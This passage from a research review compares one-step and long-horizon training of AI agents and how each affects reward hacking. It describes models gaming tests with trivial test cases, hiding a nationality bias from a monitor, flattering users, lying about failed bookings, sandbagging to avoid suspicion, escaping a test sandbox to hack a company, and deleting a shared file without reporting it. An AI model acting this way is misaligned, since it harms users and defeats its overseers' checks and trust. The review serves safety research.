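Knox and colleagues found a partial remedy by treating the end of a task as a place where the agent remains forever and earns nothing, and including some of this waiting in the paths that the simulated people compared. This gives the learned scores a reference point at 0. In 30 grid worlds, the change brought the best score in each state significantly closer to 0 at every dataset size. It did not make those scores exactly 0, and they warn that biases toward or against ending a task still appear frequently.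 They had not worked out what determines the sign of the best loop in a given case.

The two agents performed equally well in 93 percent of runs, so treating advantage as reward is often harmless. The regret model also fits real people only roughly. Still, the case for acting greedily on learned advantages is strong here, because doing so avoids the bias.

### Keeping the long horizon

Modification-Considering Value Learning, or MCVL (2026), instead lets the agent keep learning over many steps but has it reject suspect updates. The agent starts with a rough idea of which outcomes are good. Before it learns from a new experience, it compares how it would behave with and without the update, judging both by its current values. It discards the update if the resulting behavior would be worse by those values.

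In Camera Dropbox, such an agent might by chance score twice after blocking the camera. If its current values favor delivering a single box quickly, learning from the second point would lead it to waste moves on the camera, so it would reject the update. It could still learn a long, unfamiliar route for delivering one box, which a one-step agent might miss if its overseer did not understand why the first move was useful.

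MCVL therefore needs less from the overseer at each step, but it relies more on the agent's initial values. If the agent already believes that two boxes are better than one, it has no reason to reject the hack. It might also reject a genuine correction, much as the rock-collecting agent described earlier avoided its user. A one-step agent would change its behavior as soon as training on the overseer's new scores had changed its policy.

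## Training experiments with language models

In the simulated worlds, a program usually played the overseer and a step was a single move. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks in which a step is a whole written response. Each task has two steps, and the model's first response affects how well it can score on the second. The researchers used the same step scores for ordinary reinforcement learning and one-step training, which differed only in whether the score for the second response also counted toward the first.

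### Writing tests, then code

In the coding task, the model reads a short Python problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. It then sees the problem again with its tests and writes the program. The task represents, on a small scale, jobs in which people rely on an agent for part of the standard they use to judge its work.

| Response | Main score | Adjustments |
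|---|---|---|
| Tests | Average rating from a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash: 1 for a test that is valid and correct, 0.3 if it is only one of these, 0 if neither | Up to 1 point for submitting ten tests; −0.1 for bad formatting; the total has one-tenth the weight of the code score |
| Code | Share of the model's own tests that the program passes | −0.002 per character; −1 if the testing software fails |

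The rating does not measure how much of the problem the tests check, so ten copies of one easy test can earn full marks. Suppose a varied set of tests and a trivial set both earn full marks, which add 0.2 to the reward after weighting. The model's program then passes 70 percent of the varied tests or all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, ordinary training credits the varied set with 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 and the trivial set with 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. One-step training credits each set with 0.2, so it creates no incentive to favor the trivial one.

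Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the problems and the model's sampling of words. Ordinary training led to higher recorded reward than one-step training, but it produced programs that did worse on high-quality tests the researchers had held back.

The cheating developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training updates, both models were writing better code, but the ordinary one was already writing narrower tests. For example, when the task was to write a program that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a text, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty text, while the one-step model also tested whole sentences and single letters.

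After about 500 updates, the ordinary model was cheating openly. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the call to Python's sorting function made the program eight characters shorter, which raised the score by 0.016 points. Later, the model settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always returned the same value.

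Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the model tried multi-step cheating under both methods, but one-step training didn't reinforce it. Easy tests are less likely to contain mistakes, so one-step training could have favored them slightly, but this didn't cause a similar collapse.

The model could still cheat within a single step in this task, for example by writing a program that recognizes the ten test inputs and returns a stored answer for each.

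### Deciding on loans

In the loan task, the model reads an invented application and summarizes the factors relevant to a decision. It then sees only its own summary and accepts or rejects the application. A frozen copy of Gemini Flash monitors the summary and subtracts up to 1 point for references to nationality. The decision earns +1 if it matches the recorded answer and −1 if it doesn't.

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately biased the recorded answers. They first marked an application for acceptance if the applicant's income exceeded expenses, then reversed a random 30 percent of the answers. Finally, they made every applicant marked for acceptance Welsh and every other applicant English. The correct answer thus matched cash flow 70 percent of the time and nationality 100 percent of the time. The best average reward without using nationality was

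0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

In five runs of each method, one-step training reached about 0.4 and ordinary training exceeded that. The monitor penalized almost nothing in either case, with average penalties below 0.002. The model had learned from ordinary training to use nationality in its decisions, and the monitor did not detect this even though it could read everything the model wrote.

To check this directly, the researchers swapped the applicants' nationalities and left the rest of each application, including the recorded answer, unchanged. The average reward would fall from +1 to −1 for a model that decided purely by nationality and stay the same for one that ignored it. The ordinary model's reward fell sharply, while the one-step model's hardly changed.

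Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the summary and the decision had adapted to each other. They gave the model's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini Flash and compared its decisions with those of the trained model. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did nearly as well, so the summaries could sway a model that had not been trained on them. The gap then grew until the untrained copy earned only about half as much reward as the trained model, which indicates that the cheating had come to depend on both steps.

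### When a frozen model finishes the task

The early form of cheating can still appear under one-step training if the overseer bases approval on a later result. In another version of the loan task, a frozen model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The model in training still received no credit from its own later decisions, but it learned to let nationality influence the outcome, as swapping nationalities again showed.

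Suppose the frozen model earns an average reward of 0.2 after a neutral summary and 0.6 after one that conveys nationality. The difference of 0.4 counts toward the summary's score, so greedy training will favor the summary that conveys nationality. Freezing the model prevents the learner from coordinating with its future self, but the learner can still learn what influences the frozen model.

This is the clearest language-model evidence that approval must not depend on outcomes, a condition that the causal theorem described earlier assumes. It also makes the greedy approach more expensive, because scoring steps automatically by having a model complete the task from each intermediate point can bring back the cheating that one-step training was supposed to remove.

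### How the design affected the results

The prompt in the coding task told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Google had already trained Gemini heavily on similar problems, so without this prompt the model would have had little left to learn. The prompted model started out very weak. For example, when the task was to return the smaller of two numbers, it wrote code that returned the larger.

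Without the prompt, ordinary training still led to multi-step cheating and one-step training did not, so the difference in safety doesn't depend on the prompt. The improvement in programming is harder to interpret, because the model may partly have learned to disregard an instruction to fail. In early versions of the task, the model initially tried to cheat so rarely that both methods produced safe behavior.

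In one experiment on the loan task, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary model still left nationality out of its summaries while using it in its decisions. This is evidence that the monitor's penalty did not cause the concealment. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already disposed not to mention nationality before this training. A model with different habits might mention nationality openly or find another way to cheat.

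The reversed sign also shows that the monitor contributed little. It seldom had anything to penalize, so it gave the one-step model almost no guidance on writing a summary. The model behaved well mainly because it was under no pressure to pass on nationality. This supports the claim that one-step training removes an incentive, but it provides little evidence about whether an overseer's foresight can guide a language model through a difficult task.

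A third environment produced no useful contrast. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and each agent had a private price limit for every item. The winner earned the difference between its limit and the price it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions. With limits of $10 and $6, the agent with the higher limit would earn about $4 through competitive bidding, but $9.99 if the other agent agreed to let it win for a cent.

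Farquhar and colleagues expected agents trained on one auction at a time to compete and agents trained on the whole series to take turns winning at low prices. The agents trained on single auctions did compete. Those trained on the whole series sometimes tried to coordinate and earned more when they did, but they always went back to competing. The researchers think this was probably because it is difficult to train several agents at once over longer episodes. Ordinary training therefore does not reliably find a profitable multi-step strategy. The contrast between the methods appeared in only two of the three language-model environments.

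The main limitation is that the two successful tasks test neither resource acquisition nor resistance to shutdown. The model could not gain money, computer access or influence for later use, and no one could switch it off partway through. It could prepare only by writing tests or a summary that made its next response more rewarding. It also had no private space to plan before responding. The tasks show that one-step training can stop a language model from learning to set up its own next reward, but they are too short to show what would happen over hundreds of steps.

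### Showing raters the consequences

Farquhar and colleagues want overseers to judge actions without seeing how they turn out, while Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue for nearly the opposite. They studied chatbots that give advice about products, restaurants and courses. A user who rates a shopping chatbot straight after the conversation has to guess whether the purchase will turn out well, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making the user too optimistic.

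The proposed remedy is *hindsight simulation*. After the conversation, a language model simulates what the user would buy and whether the product would meet the user's needs. The rater sees the simulated outcome before giving feedback. In the training experiments, a language model also served as the rater.

In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available televisions had it. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely told the customer that two of them did, while one trained with simulated hindsight said that none did.

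Liang and colleagues then tested the finished shopping chatbots on 200 people. They scored true utility as 0 if the person bought nothing, −1 if the purchase failed the stated requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
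| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown the difference. The main improvement was fewer false or exaggerated claims about products. On a separate benchmark for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685. The score was 0.700 with immediate feedback and only slightly lower, 0.667, with hindsight.

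Hindsight helped here because the simulated result measured something the customer cared about. In the loan task, the result came from deliberately biased answers, so relying on it rewarded the bias. In the coding task, the effect of hindsight could depend on which test results the overseer saw. An overseer who saw a program pass all ten of the model's own tests might give trivial tests a high rating, but would not after seeing the same program fail good held-out tests.

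Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's assumptions about the world, provided those assumptions don't come from the conversation. Such a simulator protects against false claims about a television, but it doesn't remove the incentive to set up an outcome that looks good for the wrong reason, as happened with the frozen loan model.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend foresight for future systems whose plans people may not understand, along with other methods to catch errors within a single step. Hindsight seems better for shopping advice, where a customer can easily check the result.

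### Persuading people within one response

Earlier experiments show how much damage a single response can do. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The rewards were based on human feedback or on an automatic imitation of how people evaluate programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

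In the question-answering task, training with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. Training with a more general reward model raised it from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. In the programming task, the share rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. Evaluators approved more of the models' work overall after training, although it was correct barely more often than before.

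The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed such tests and failed harder ones. Evaluators made more mistakes on these programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

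Each answer or program was a complete response, so crediting only the current step would not have changed the incentive to persuade. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. Preventing this kind of persuasion requires a better score, whether credit covers one step or many.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports more serious behavior in conversations of only one or two turns. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on approval from simulated users. In a one-turn setting that resembled therapy, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognize and target them while treating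 the others appropriately.

In a booking task, the model's attempts to buy a ticket failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to report success because admitting the failure led to bad ratings. Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove from the training data any conversations it considered harmful. This stopped the lies about completed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training on user feedback, so developers could easily have missed the problem.

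These results matter for a greedy policy because they concern who the overseer is. A lonely user seeking reassurance and a trained evaluator may score the same conversation very differently.

Williams and colleagues also tried optimizing over as many as ten steps. They found no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable, and they concluded that their multi-step method wasn't a good enough optimizer. As with the auctions, a long horizon can look safer than it is when the learner is weak.

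### Step-by-step credit in newer systems

Since these experiments, researchers have become much more interested in how to assign credit when a language-model agent takes many turns, usually to make learning faster and more stable. A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and typically gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, based on the final result. A routine file search then gets as much credit as the decision that solved the problem. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) studies how such routine turns add noise to training.

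Several newer methods score individual turns, but this doesn't necessarily make training myopic. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes MT-GRPO, which scores an early turn partly on its own quality, such as whether a search found something useful, and partly on the final outcome. The agent can therefore still gain from an early turn that sets up a misleading result. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), describes TARL, in which a language model judges each turn. Whether such scores protect against multi-step cheating depends on whether training also credits earlier turns with later rewards.

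*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models use a discount factor of 1 and that researchers seldom try other values. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves reward hacking over multiple turns to future work and suggests that it may get worse as tasks grow longer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* did not test language models. The two-step comparisons by Farquhar and colleagues therefore remain the most direct evidence on how the credit horizon affects cheating by language models.

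In a related experiment, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) changed the credit rule but kept the scorer the same. It trained models to solve mathematics problems, using another model to rate the correctness of each reasoning step. A step normally receives credit for the sum of the ratings from that point onward, but *Stop Summation* used the lowest of those ratings instead.

Suppose a solution has three planning steps rated 1 each, followed by a wrong calculation rated −1. Summing the ratings gives the opening step a credit of 2, even though the solution fails, while taking the minimum gives it −1. Adding more planning steps increases the sum without limit but can't raise the minimum.

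With summed ratings, training collapsed after 25 updates, as the model learned to plan without solving anything. By update 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum rating instead of the sum, the best version scored 49.3, but after about 270 updates the model began to cheat by giving empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you." The scorer rated these replies highly because it had no information that nothing would follow. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3.

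Cheng and colleagues did not test one-step credit, and it might not have helped. The scorer rated steps on whether they were correct, not on whether they brought the solution closer, so a greedy model could keep choosing safe planning steps over a calculation that might be wrong.

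## Observations and tests of commercial systems

Chatbots are the closest thing to a greedy agent in wide public use. Developers usually ask people to compare single responses, then fit a scoring model to the comparisons and train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. A response's score doesn't depend on what happens later in the conversation.

### Chatbots as greedy agents

In 2023, Knox and colleagues examined this method, which developers had already used for ChatGPT, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They argued that counting only the current response's score is hard to justify if that score is a reward, but makes sense if it is an optimal advantage. The code is the same under both interpretations.

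Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form without naming a country. Guessing the country is worth 5 points to the user now and nothing later. Asking is worth 1 point now and leads to an answer worth 8. If raters score the immediate benefit, a greedy chatbot guesses. If they score advantage, an action's total value minus that of the best action, asking gets 0 and guessing gets 5 − 9 = −4, so the chatbot asks.

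It is unclear which of these assumptions describes real raters. The best evidence that people judge advantage comes from a delivery game. Comparisons of single responses produce the same scoring model under either assumption, so a good fit can't show which one is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues agree that this kind of training closely resembles MONA. They consider it safer than training on the results of whole conversations, because it does not reward a reply for leading to a better rating later.

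The training is one-step only if a whole response counts as a single action. The model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI's early method gave no reward until the last token, when the reward was the score for the full text. Training can therefore reinforce an opening sentence because it makes a later claim more persuasive. There is much more room for this in a long report than in a two-line reply.

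### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the model shifts toward the higher-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

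A small change in weights can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering reply therefore scores higher when w exceeds one third.

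The model did not need a long-term plan to benefit from flattery, because a flattering reply gets a thumbs-up immediately. A one-step learner therefore gains as much from flattery as any other learner. This matches the controlled experiments in which models learned to persuade their raters within a single response.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

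In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ratings collected a month later might have penalized advice that pleased people at first but turned out badly. They might also have rewarded replies that made users dependent on the chatbot, if dependent users give higher ratings. Keeping the horizon short avoids the second problem, but someone other than the user may then have to identify flattery that the user enjoys.

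### A feed that ranks posts by expected reactions

Social media feeds are a simpler case because nobody has to judge long-term consequences. The ranking code that X (formerly Twitter) published in 2023 predicted how likely a user was to like a post, reply to it or otherwise engage with it. It combined these predictions into a score and put high-scoring posts first.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users of X to its ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their views on several current issues became more conservative. The switch didn't significantly change which party they identified with.

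Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect. The researchers traced this to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking was turned off. The ranking scored each post mainly by the reaction it would get, yet it changed what people saw weeks later, and apparently what they thought.

This doesn't show that the system gained anything by changing anyone's opinions. The shift may have been a side effect, and an analysis of incentives excludes side effects. Companies also commonly compare versions of a ranking system in trials lasting weeks. Choosing the version with the most engagement can favor one that changes its users, as Krueger and colleagues found when they selected among simulated news recommenders.

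### Training on finished tasks

An agent that searches the web, edits files and runs programs takes many steps to complete one task, and having people rate each step is expensive. Developers can instead score each attempt at the whole task by its result, for instance by running tests on the agent's code. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reinforcement learning on scored attempts is now an important part of training the most capable language models.

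In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a language model with rewards only for correct final answers and proper formatting. This training raised the model's success rate on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Each attempt was one long response, which is a single step in the sense used for chatbots. When an agent uses tools, a reward for the final result covers many steps, because each search or command returns new information.

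DeepSeek also explained why it stopped scoring intermediate steps of reasoning, in one of the few public statements by a developer that bear on one-step approval. It had trouble defining a step and judging whether each step was correct. Training a model to judge the steps encouraged reward hacking and required retraining that took extra resources. An overseer who approves an agent's actions one at a time also faces the first two problems. But DeepSeek did not object to short-sighted credit itself, and most methods that score intermediate steps still add up the scores.

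Developers seldom publish how they divide credit among an agent's actions, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a product's training was myopic or how far back developers applied a final score to earlier actions.

### Cheating by capable agents

Some recent cases look much like the blocked camera in Camera Dropbox. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that during a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and one from Anthropic. In the Anthropic case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

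In a more serious case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Access to Hugging Face's computers was useful to the agents only as a way to get a better result, so it was an instrumental gain in the ordinary sense.

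These agents carried out plans in which early actions were useful only later. This doesn't show that they learned to do so from long-horizon credit, because a model that knows a lot about software and testing may be able to work out such a plan for the first time during a task.

Tests that count cheating across many models are more systematic. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests cheated without being prompted to, and that most did not admit it when asked. The institute classified an action as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Another language model checked each agent's full record of reasoning and actions. The institute treated its counts as lower bounds because this monitor could miss cases.

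In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The agents worked on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

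| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences are large, but they can't be used to estimate the effect of the training horizon, because these models also differ in size, data, safety training, reward signals and probably much else. Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. The low rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show that an agent capable of long tasks doesn't have to cheat often in tests like these. The results leave open how the companies achieved this and whether the rates would stay low when nothing indicates a test.

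The rates also combine one-step and multi-step cheating. Deleting the shared file is a single action, so myopic training would have prevented it only if the overseer knew that another team needed the file or was cautious enough to disapprove anyway.

Hu and colleagues describe a remedy that doesn't change the horizon. Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method instead directs what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. It prevented cheating in their experiments, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

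### Copying a cheat that someone has rejected

Agents also affect one another through the work they leave behind. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) had agents solve problems while sharing a record of their submissions. The study comprised 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

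Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

If these agents had only been trying to please whoever judged their work, a rejection should have deterred more of them. Some may have been imitating an example or learned from it that a shortcut existed. One-step approval would not remove either cause.

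In the experiments with networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. An overseer scoring one agent's submission for its long-run effects would therefore also have to consider who else might read it.

### Whose preferences does a model follow?

Seeing a model cheat doesn't show what it is trying to achieve. A model that aims to help its users and one that aims to score well behave the same way whenever the score rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished these aims by changing what models believed about the *grader*, the automated process that scores their work in training.

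Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. If both copies write code in the style their grader prefers, the model is favoring the grader over users. The documents had to include both preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too.

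Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations.

They then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They made 36 variants of each checkpoint with different beliefs about code style and ran them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, company leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less when those three conflicted with one another. The trend toward the grader was strong in some evaluations and uncertain in others.

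A second test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
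|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of the first rate minus that of the second. Højmark and colleagues use this measure for coding style because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent can move little further in that direction. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before reading any documents, so documents saying that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed that rate. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made the checkpoint keep its promise.

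The o3 run used outcome-based training, which is long-horizon whenever an attempt involves several actions. But there was no one-step version of o3 to compare it with, and the test doesn't measure how far ahead a model looks for reward. A model that cared only about the score for its current action would also break a promise if it believed the overseer wanted it to. Unlike a far-sighted model, it would have no reason to spend effort now on gaining control of later scores, but none of the tasks gave models an opportunity to do that.

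Models can also recognize such tests. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and wrote what the user wanted, which could make a reward-seeking model look better than it is.

The effect may not be general. In December 2026, vigji, a student on an AI safety course, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that the effect did not appear. But Højmark and colleagues found that teaching a model to cheat strengthened the effect in both models they tested this on. For one choice of code style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

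### Why a habit of pleasing the grader might spread

Biologists use the Price equation to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. Let s be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which a training update multiplies that response's probability. If each response's trait stays fixed, then

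change in the average of s = covariance of ω and s

Suppose 20 percent of a model's responses involve guessing what the grader wants. These succeed 80 percent of the time and the others 60 percent, for an average of 64 percent. If an update multiplies each response's probability in proportion to its success, the factor is 0.80 / 0.64 = 1.25 for responses that involve guessing and 0.60 / 0.64 ≈ 0.94 for the others. The share of responses that involve guessing rises from 20 to 25 percent.

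The calculation is the same if the guessing contributes nothing but tends to accompany better work, which is what "hitchhiking" in the paper's title refers to. In the paper's simulations, a trait spread to different degrees in runs with identical reward curves, depending on how it was distributed among rewarded responses, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice the difference.

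*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each update in which a strategy helps multiplies its odds by 1.05. After 100 updates in a single environment, the odds of a trick that works only there and the odds of a general habit of working out what the grader wants have both grown about 130-fold. If the developer instead divides the 100 updates evenly among ten environments, each local trick helps in only ten updates, so its odds grow about 1.6-fold. The general habit helps in all 100, so its odds still grow about 130-fold.

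This calculation does not depend on the horizon. One-step credit changes ω, so a habit that is rewarded only at later steps no longer gains from those rewards. But a habit of working out what the overseer wants to hear is rewarded immediately, and training a greedy agent on many kinds of task might favor it just as strongly. Højmark and colleagues found that this habit grew in one outcome-based run. No one has tested in a commercial system whether it would grow under one-step approval, or whether it would then stay limited to the current score.

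### Reasoning about future training

The distinction between myopic training and myopic reasoning matters most when a model reasons about its own training. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both cases, because in each the model does what it believes the grader rewards.

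A model that expects training to change its goals, and wants to keep them, might choose its answers for their effect on its later versions. That effect lies outside any score the model could receive for its current task.

One-step training would discourage a model from reasoning about how to preserve its goals only where that reasoning lowers its score. Training penalizes a model that gives a worse answer to avoid changing its goals, but not one that gives the approved answer for the same reason, since that answer gets full approval. Long-horizon training has the same limitation.

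Models can also acquire such habits before reinforcement learning starts. Many developers first train a model to imitate good responses, often written by an earlier model, the *teacher*. Google DeepMind researchers have traced many of Gemini's safety-related traits to this stage. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined one such trait, a tendency to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test, and found that much of it came from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the tendency, but dropping the prompts from the data did not.

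A model trained with strictly one-step approval could still start with habits from a teacher model that learned by long-horizon reinforcement learning. To find out what one-step training does to a model's aims, researchers would need to know where its earlier training data came from as well as how its training assigned credit.
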